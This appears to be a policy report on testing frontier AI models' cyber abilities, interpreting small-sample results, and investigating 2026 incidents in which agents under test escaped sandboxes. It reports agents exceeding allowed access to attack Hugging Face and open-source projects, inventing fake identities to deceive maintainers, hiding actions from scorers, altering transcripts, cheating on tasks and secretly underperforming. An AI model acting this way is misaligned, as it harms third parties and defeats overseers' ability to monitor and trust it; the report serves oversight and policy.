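The method's main weakness is that nobody sees the answers. A score of zero might mean that the model lacks the ability, that it refused every question, or that the program had a bug. Evaluators can reduce this problem by practising with harmless questions first, or by letting a cleared tester read a sample of the answers. Agents are even harder to test, because the tools and simulated networks they use must also run in a protected environment. Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, since a hardware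 flaw could expose both the weights and the questions.

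## Designing the tests and reading the results

A concern such as "this model makes cyberattacks easier" is too vague to test. Evaluators have to name a specific harm, work out the steps that lead to it, and find out whether the model has the ability that each step needs. Suppose a report warns that a model could take over a company's computer network with almost no human help. An evaluator might break the attack down like this:

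| Step | Ability the model needs | Possible test | Result that would ease the concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | Exploit a flaw in an exposed system, or trick an employee | Attack tasks using recently discovered flaws | It fails even with good tools and a large budget |
| Spread | Steal credentials, plan over many steps and recover from mistakes | A simulated network of linked machines | It gets stuck early in every run |
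| Stay hidden | Notice monitoring and avoid it | The same network with defenders who respond | The defenders stop nearly every run |
| Do damage | Control the systems that matter to the company | A simulated factory or payment system | It reaches the systems but can't operate them |

The attack needs all four steps, so it is reassuring if the model reliably fails at one of them, unless a person could easily do that step instead. For example, a model that can't trick employees is still dangerous if criminals can buy stolen passwords and use the model for the other steps.

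The evaluator should also run the test on older and rival models, including one that anyone can download, as in the comparison test suggested for Fable 5. Human baselines, which record how long skilled people need to do the same task, help officials judge how hard the task is.

To measure how much a model would help a human attacker, evaluators give the same task to two similar groups of people, only one of which has the model, and compare the results. Testing the model alone is faster because evaluators don't have to recruit and supervise participants, but it doesn't show how much the model would help an attacker. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI did not measure this kind of help in its December 2026 test.

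Finally, the evaluator should write down before the first run which results would count for and against the concern. Someone who decides afterwards can nearly always find a measure on which the model looks dangerous, or one on which it looks safe.

### UK AISI's 32-step network

UK AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, at first mostly with short tasks that each need one or two skills. It built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines in four sections, to test whether a model could link many steps. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

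Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

UK AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done.

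The simulation was easier to attack than many real networks because it had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The designers had also built in a route to the goal. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

### What ten attempts can show

The rise from three successes to six looks like a doubling of ability, but ten attempts are too few to establish that. Results vary from run to run, so officials need to know the underlying success rate, meaning the share of attempts the model would win over a very large number of runs. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for it. The Wilson formula works well for small samples:

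interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, it gives about 31% to 83%.

The intervals overlap a lot, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the two versions directly. Together they succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time, so the difference by itself is only weak evidence of improvement. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, though that also comes from a small sample.

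Evaluators would need about 40 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of clearly distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. That isn't necessarily expensive. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on a later network had a median cost of $168, and at that price 40 attempts would cost about $6,700. Evaluators can also learn more from each run by counting completed steps instead of takeovers, although some steps are much harder than others.

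If a test of n independent trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is close to 3/n. When the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, and the bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Trials with no failure | Exact upper bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
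|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

If a safeguard blocks all 300 attacks that testers try, up to 1% of similar attacks could still get through. At a 1% rate, someone who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so the company would also need to notice and ban people who keep trying.

The rule holds only if the trials are independent. If the testers used 300 rewordings of one jailbreak, a filter that blocked the first would probably block the rest, and the true failure rate against new jailbreaks could be far above 1%.

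### Why a failure may reveal little

A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for poor elicitation. A model given bad tools or too little time may fail 300 times at a task it could otherwise do. In the earlier worked example, poor elicitation more than doubled the chance that a model had a serious flaw after a negative result. A success is usually stronger evidence, because a model that completes a task once without cheating has the ability to do it.

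UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each of its shorter cyber tasks to keep results comparable over time. Six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six on every attempt under the limit, and it also solved the sixth every time once UK AISI removed the limit.

Prompts also affect scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese company's model scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without a prompt that the developer had supplied. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt would have attributed the lower scores to the model.

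Sometimes a model fails at a step that the evaluators weren't interested in. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower. UK AISI pointed out that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

A good evaluator raises the token budget until the results stop improving, tries several sets of tools, and includes some tasks the model is known to be able to do. Failure on those tasks points to a fault in the set-up. UK AISI's results on The Last Ones were still improving at 100 million tokens, so even the ten-attempt figures probably understate what the models could do.

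Testers should at least match the effort they expect from an attacker. If the model runs on a company's servers, the attacker might be a criminal group working for several months. If its weights are public, attackers have years and can retrain it, so a negative result after two weeks of prompting deserves much less trust.

### UK AISI's tests of the Astra models

By July 2026, four publicly released closed models had finished The Last Ones, and the best of them did so in 7 of 10 attempts. UK AISI had begun building harder networks by then. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months on Zero Energy, the network it used in its December test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

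Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and nobody planted a route to the goal. UK AISI also ran it without internet access, after agents in an earlier test had acted against real people and organisations. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated fault cut one other GPT-6 Astra run short. By the rule above, GPT-6.2 Astra's true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, but chance can't plausibly explain the gap between it and GPT-5.6 Sol, which always failed.

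The test's main flaw was a configuration error that let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Every run had this advantage, so the 23 successes don't show whether the models could have got that far unaided, and more runs would not have fixed the problem. UK AISI plans to test separate starting points inside and outside the network. It had also switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

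Other differences made the test harder than some real attacks. The National Cyber Security Centre noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. UK AISI also described the results as the models' minimum abilities. The results are good evidence that an Astra model with its safeguards off could take over a small, unmonitored network once an attacker got it inside, but weak evidence about how often it could get inside or avoid a competent security team.

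UK AISI's September test of GPT-6 Astra was a propensity test, which measures what a model tends to do. A model can do badly on one even if its abilities are modest. UK AISI gave the model a simulated security task, with the cyber classifiers off and limits on which systems it was allowed to attack. The evaluators recorded how often the model broke those limits to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install.

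GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply chain attack from start to finish in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In some runs, the model created fake identities to deceive software developers, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

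The percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks out of 48 runs each. If those were the real counts, the 95% intervals would be about 18% to 43% and 2% to 17%. These intervals don't overlap, so this difference would be much better supported than the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

UK AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't fully explain its behaviour. The model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2% may therefore depend partly on that reply, and repeating the test with a clear refusal would be useful.

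UK AISI thinks the main limitation is that the model may have recognised the simulation. This could bias the result in either direction. A model that detects a test may behave unusually well, or it may attack more freely because nobody can get hurt.

Testers can search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and make the simulation more realistic, but a model might notice the test without writing that down. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that OpenAI found Astra could secretly underperform in tests that instructed it to evade monitoring. This shows that the model can do so, not that it normally does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still warns that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable.

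### Testing open-weight models without the developer's consent

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse to have the model tested. In April 2026, CAISI ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own cloud servers, using the developer's recommended settings. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the set-up worked.

CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. It ran the model on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, which made it less likely that their answers were in the model's training data.

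To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated both values from the results of many models and converted them to a scale on which every additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve a task about 93% of the time if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it half the time.

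CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model had appeared level with American models released only about two months earlier.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three of the nine benchmarks explain most of the gap:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
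|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 32% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was within about seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on the other six benchmarks. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so the three benchmarks in the table carried about half the total weight. CAISI also ran only some of the hacking challenges on DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated the rest of the score.

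Brand and Lambert add that CAISI's simple software tools may not have brought out any model's full ability, and that the gap is three to seven months on another index. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* also disputes CAISI's claim that the gap is widening, and suggests that the centre has a political agenda.

The critics are right that "eight months" sounds more precise than it is, but they have not shown that CAISI rigged the result. CAISI chose its tests in advance, and a model may do worse on private tasks because it memorised some of the public ones. In July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before GLM-5.2. UK AISI also found the two models similar on its own short cyber tasks. An official worried about hacking should use these cyber scores and ignore a combined figure that includes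 school mathematics.

CAISI made political criticism of its first DeepSeek evaluation easier by reporting a serious safety result alongside a political one. NIST (2025) reported that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. It also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated more Chinese Communist Party narratives. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation an attempt to protect corporate power and said it contained no evidence of spyware. His objection does not address the jailbreak figures, but readers who distrust the political findings may dismiss those figures too.

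The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 compared models on The Last Ones network and on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 finished the network in 1 of 10 attempts. It never turned a V8 flaw into full control over what the software runs, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average, according to NIST. The 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 7% on Kimi K3's success rate with V8 flaws. But the flaws were 41 different tasks in one program, not repeated trials, so the bound doesn't apply to other software. The test also left the top American models unnamed, as Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, so the comparison is hard for outsiders to check.

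A different test design can reverse the ranking. In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security tested models inside its own four-agent hacking system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws, more than any of five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The test used medium-sized web applications and included no Anthropic models. It shows which model worked best in that system, but a government would need further tests before concluding that DeepSeek's model was the most dangerous.

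Safeguard tests on open-weight models have an extra weakness because anyone can download the weights and train the model to stop refusing. CAISI did not test versions of GLM-5.2 altered this way, and says its results show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. Even those results depended on how CAISI phrased the task. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused during ten tasks that required it to write working attacks.

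### Cheating, memory and scoring

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

Cheating means getting the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by finding the answer file or exploiting a bug in the scoring program. Suppose a model honestly completes 40 of 100 tasks, cheats on 30 and fails 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the evaluator excludes the 30 runs with cheating.

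None of the three methods for scoring a run in which the model cheated is always right. The model may have been able to do the task properly, so counting the run as a failure could understate its ability, while counting it as a success could credit the model with a skill it doesn't have. The best remedy is to fix the loophole and run the task again. If there is no time for that, the evaluator should publish the result under each method and describe the cheating. In a cyber test, breaking into the scoring program may itself be a worrying ability.

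In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the records of what a model did in at least a sample of runs, as well as the final scores.

Memorised code can also inflate a model's score. The security company Irregular tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could find flaws in published software. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. In a separate test, the model kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular told it not to.

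Newer tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the V8 benchmark, but the company worried that the model had seen some of the material in training. OpenAI then built a version from 20 flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score also can't show how much further a model's ability goes. Irregular avoids this by including very hard challenges in its own benchmark. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any in the top tier, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

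Officials should also check what a test awards points for. CAISI's biology safeguard test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that gives long, confident and useless instructions would look less safe than one that gives a short, accurate hint. That is acceptable in a test of refusals, but the score doesn't measure how much the model would help someone make a weapon.

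### A checklist for evaluation reports

An official can judge most reports without rerunning the tests. If the result is negative, the rows on the model version, effort and number of runs matter most. If it is positive, the official should look first for cheating, memorised answers and faults in the set-up.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| What harm did the test address? | A specific harm and the step towards it that the evaluator tested | A general rating such as "medium cyber risk" |
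| Which model did the evaluator test? | The exact version, with a list of safeguards on and off | Only the product's name |
| What did the evaluator compare it with? | Named models under the same conditions, and timed human experts | Unnamed rivals, or people's times based only on guesses |
| How hard did the evaluator try? | Tools, prompts and budgets, and whether more would have helped | A failure with no account of the effort |
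| How many independent runs were there? | Counts and confidence intervals | A percentage alone |
| When did the evaluator choose the tests and pass marks? | Before the first run | After seeing some results |
| Did the model cheat or remember answers? | A review of the records, with scores calculated both ways | One score and no review |
| Did the model recognise the test? | How often it said so, and how its behaviour changed | No mention of the possibility |
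| How did the test differ from real use? | Each difference, and whether it made the task easier or harder | A claim that the test was "realistic" |
| What could the evaluator not see or publish? | A list of refused access and redactions, with reasons | No statement about access |

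## Containing the tests and investigating when containment fails

Evaluators test what an AI agent can do by giving it real tools, a hard goal and plenty of time, usually with the safeguards off. These conditions also make the agent dangerous if it can reach anything outside the test. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and at UK AISI acted against real organisations, though nobody had told them to.

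Evaluators normally run agents in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from other systems. Complete isolation would spoil many tests because agents often need to install software. OpenAI therefore let its agents use an internal store of software packages, and the agents found ways to reach the internet through it.

Impossible tasks add to the risk. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require a model to exploit a particular flaw in real software. OpenAI writes in its technical report of 26 August that no model had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with more time to reason were also more likely to use the board. Evaluators could lower the risk by removing broken tasks and setting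 shorter time limits, but shorter limits also make a capability test less informative.

Ordinary customers face much less of this danger. In its own experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's agents had been misusing the package store for months. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for each other there, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run.

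After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents had internet access again the next day.

The agents then ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI did not notice a problem until 19 July, when agents attacking its own systems set off an alert. It connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and told the public the next day.

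Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and that the leaders in charge of detection had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. The restart on 7 July looks like the worst mistake, because OpenAI had just found a serious breach and fixed the flaw behind it, apparently without working out what the agents were trying to do.

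### What the investigators examined and found

Two investigations of OpenAI's side of the incident led to public reports on 26 August.

| | OpenAI, advised by the security company CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the agents got out, what they reached, why controls failed and what to change | What the agents did, how they reasoned and how they worked together |
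| Period covered | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the evidence from 7 July onward |
| Evidence | OpenAI's own systems, training records and models | About 1,300 transcripts, more than 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Time taken | Just over five weeks from the discovery to publication | Six days on site, and four weeks from first arrival to publication |
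| Main weakness | The company was examining its own conduct | OpenAI set the scope and could redact the report |

CrowdStrike's involvement added little independence to OpenAI's account, because OpenAI hired the firm to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Companies often use this arrangement to keep an adviser's findings confidential.

Wijk and colleagues from METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents communicated on the main message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also attributes most of the activity to the research model. Both reports connect the attack to impossible tasks and persistent agents, and both describe agents trying to hide their actions, mainly from the automated scoring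 program rather than from people.

The agents could have cheated without Hugging Face. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

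The accounts differ on why the agents attacked. Fortune (2026), reporting on Hugging Face's own investigation, describes them as looking for answers to the test, and OpenAI also says they were trying to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their explanation is better supported, because many agents already had a way to produce the answers and discussed the scorer at length in their reasoning. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore probably not have stopped the attack.

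The reports also differ on the reliability of the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained altered records, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The only alterations they noticed were small, obvious experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its scoring and monitoring systems receive. The two statements may concern different logs, but neither report makes clear whether they do.

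METR and Redwood could not check several things that a government would want to know:

- **Training.** How the behaviour arose was outside the agreed scope, so the main evidence on this is OpenAI's own. The company found that rule-breaking of this kind had increased during training, partly because some of it earned rewards.
- **The main model.** OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so the researchers couldn't rerun any part of the incident.
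- **The early messages.** OpenAI wiped the package store's message board on 6 July, and the team saw only one transcript from before then.
- **The later messages.** OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to delete or change entries. The team thinks significant changes were unlikely but can't rule them out.
- **The end of the attack.** Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why, so luck may have limited the damage.

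Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, read most of the transcripts for the team. The researchers caught one copy describing a malicious act too charitably. They found no deliberate lie, but were not confident they would have noticed one.

### The part governments played

Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agents' activity only after the FBI had been notified, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI's own dates are consistent with this sequence. By 23 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation, a White House official said in Reuters'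 *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026).

None of this was a government investigation of the agents' behaviour, and no public body is known to have examined their transcripts. CAISI would have been an obvious choice, but any role it had is not public. It could have worked on the case without the public learning of it, because its publications were reportedly limited. Senator Ted Budd (2026) had written to the White House about those reported limits on 26 June.

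A letter from AI leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), asked for a thorough investigation supported by independent auditors. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Democrats (2026) asked Sam Altman for a briefing and wrote that OpenAI had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed a bill that would have the Commerce Department accredit auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security, according to the Office of Ted Lieu.

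The administration preferred a looser arrangement. In August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described a network of connections that could adapt to a breach and fix it quickly (CyberScoop, 2026). The White House's unpublished framework had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The European Commission had stronger powers and used them to send written questions. It also received an incident report from OpenAI about a separate case, in which agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI filed it promptly.

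*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, points out that what policymakers learned depended on voluntary disclosure. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. That would be an improvement, but a company could still limit the questions, as OpenAI did. Many countries have a public investigator for air crashes who sets the scope and can demand evidence. Serious AI incidents need a similar investigator, even if that investigator hires METR or another outside group to do the technical work.

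### UK AISI's test on the open internet

One of the summer's incidents happened at a government institute, UK AISI, when it set out to compare a new simulated network with an older one. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in all, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

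| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About 21% of Mythos 5's runs went wrong, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model's runs would go wrong, because the runs were not independent. One agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the actions, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left behind.

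In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the task. It invented people to vouch for the code and contacted the project's real maintainers. When a member of the public warned that the code was malware, the agent planned to delay a fake reviewer's comment so that it would look independent. A maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found that the incident caused no real-world harm, although the agent briefly gained access to an isolated environment where the person who gave the warning had opened the code. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces part of the institute's technical report.

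UK AISI had opened the internet connection itself so that agents could download tools, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also stresses that the agents had not broken out of anything. Some prompts contained errors that made the task look impossible by permitted means, but these errors can't fully explain the behavior, because agents acted the same way in other runs with correct instructions. The institute admits that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

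Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open connection and missing classifiers. He is right that the institute should have foreseen some attempt to attack real systems, especially as OpenAI had disclosed its own incident on 21 July, four days before the first of these actions. The extent of the deception was harder to predict, because UK AISI had never before seen an agent target real people with social engineering (manipulating someone into helping an attacker).

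The institute responded well once it knew. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and within an hour of the alert, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. The institute worked with GitHub, where the agent had posted the code, to remove what the agents had left and warn the users the agents had contacted. It published its account on 4 August. But the agents had been active for up to three days, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which detected traffic through an anonymity network. An agent using an ordinary connection might have continued longer.

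UK AISI now requires evaluators to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. It is also checking past tests for similar behaviour. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, which a government institute needs as much as a company does.

### Anthropic, Irregular and the other incidents

On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed the three intrusions by its own models, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's announcement had prompted the company to start looking. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past cyber test runs on 23 July and suspended its cyber evaluations the same day, according to TechTimes' *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. The suspension evidently did not cover every outside tester, since UK AISI was still running Mythos 5 on 28 July.

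Finding intrusions only after searching old records suggests that nobody was watching closely enough at the time. It also means the number of known incidents depends on how hard companies look. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though not all of these cases reached an outside organisation.

Irregular disclosed an incident on the same day that UK AISI published its account, and CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes both disclosures. Noqta, a technology site, reports that an agent in one of Irregular's tests found login details on a live website and used them to operate there. Irregular paused its evaluations, notified those affected and corrected its configuration. OpenAI promised to revisit the isolation, stopping rules and escalation procedures for high-risk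 tests that outside companies run on its models.

An evaluator is right to pause testing while it looks for the fault, but a long pause leaves officials without new results about models that people may already be using.

### Duties of whoever commissions a test

Before the first run, someone outside the test team should try to escape the sandbox and send data to the internet, including through shared services such as a package store. That person should also review any access the design deliberately allows. At UK AISI, the sandbox would have passed a check that it worked as designed, because the design allowed internet access. If agents need software, the evaluator can often supply a fixed copy of it. The outside tester should also confirm that the tasks are solvable, and repeat all these checks after any significant change to the model or the network.

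Live monitoring has to cover agents' actions and, where possible, their written reasoning. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved its detection by studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

An alert is useful only if the person who receives it can stop the test. Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something, and staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one compromised Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines. A future attack may move faster, so the system should also stop a run automatically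 if nobody responds. OpenAI is still working on this.

Restarting tests after a breach deserves as much care as stopping them. Someone who doesn't need the test results should have to approve the next run, and should first ask what the agents were trying to achieve. Asking that might have delayed OpenAI's restart on 7 July.

People affected by a test need to hear about it quickly, even if the evaluator isn't yet certain of the cause. They can then change passwords and look for damage while the evaluator investigates. Any legal duty to report the incident to a regulator is separate and may allow days or weeks.

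Evaluators should timestamp each action and send logs in real time to a system that agents can't reach. OpenAI's transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so METR and Redwood had to reconstruct them. Evaluators should also preserve a copy of the model for investigators. OpenAI was sensible to lock away its research model, but an outside team could have learned more by running it again in a properly isolated environment.

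### Who is answerable

Responsibility is easiest to assign for UK AISI's incident. The institute chose the settings, ran the machines and opened the connection. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models but did not control the network. Because the institute is part of a government department, ministers answer for it in Parliament.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations share the work. The party that controls a risk should answer for it, and the party that commissions the test should make sure every risk is assigned to someone. A developer should tell evaluators about any earlier attempts by the model to escape or cheat. OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet since May, and an outside evaluator would have needed to know that before testing the same model. A contractor should answer for the environment it builds and for monitoring the runs.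 The government should answer for the settings it requests and for deciding that the test is worth the risk.

These duties belong in the contract because the law on such cases is unsettled. The Record expected the Hugging Face breach to raise questions of liability. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent could matter a great deal in a criminal case, but a company can be liable for negligence without intending harm.

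Suppose a government hires a contractor to test a developer's unreleased model, and an agent running on the model damages a hospital's booking system during the test. The developer should bear most of the cost if it concealed an earlier escape, the contractor if it left a connection open by mistake, and the government if it insisted on open internet access. The hospital shouldn't have to work out which of these happened. The government should compensate it first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

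## Acting on the results and publishing them

The institute that runs a test usually doesn't decide what happens next. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can order a company to change a product. When the White House first discussed how to respond to Anthropic's Mythos, the officials weighing in included the National Cyber Director, the Treasury and Commerce Secretaries, and the White House staff secretary, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

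### From no action to withdrawal

No law says how much evidence each response needs. The standards in this table are suggestions, with the mildest response first.

| Response | Evidence that should be enough | Who can decide |
|---|---|---|
| No action | A negative result from a test that would probably have found the problem | The official handling the report |
| Fix and re-test | A bypass that testers have reproduced and that gives some real help with a harm | The developer, or the European Commission under the AI Act |
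| Continued monitoring | A borderline result, where people would notice the harm early and could reverse it | The developer, while an institute can repeat its tests by agreement |
| Staged release | A strong and dangerous ability that defenders could also use | The developer, sometimes at a government's request, as with GPT-5.6 |
| Restriction | A serious ability that the safeguards don't contain, and no fix that would arrive in time | The developer, the Commission, or the US Commerce Department through export controls |
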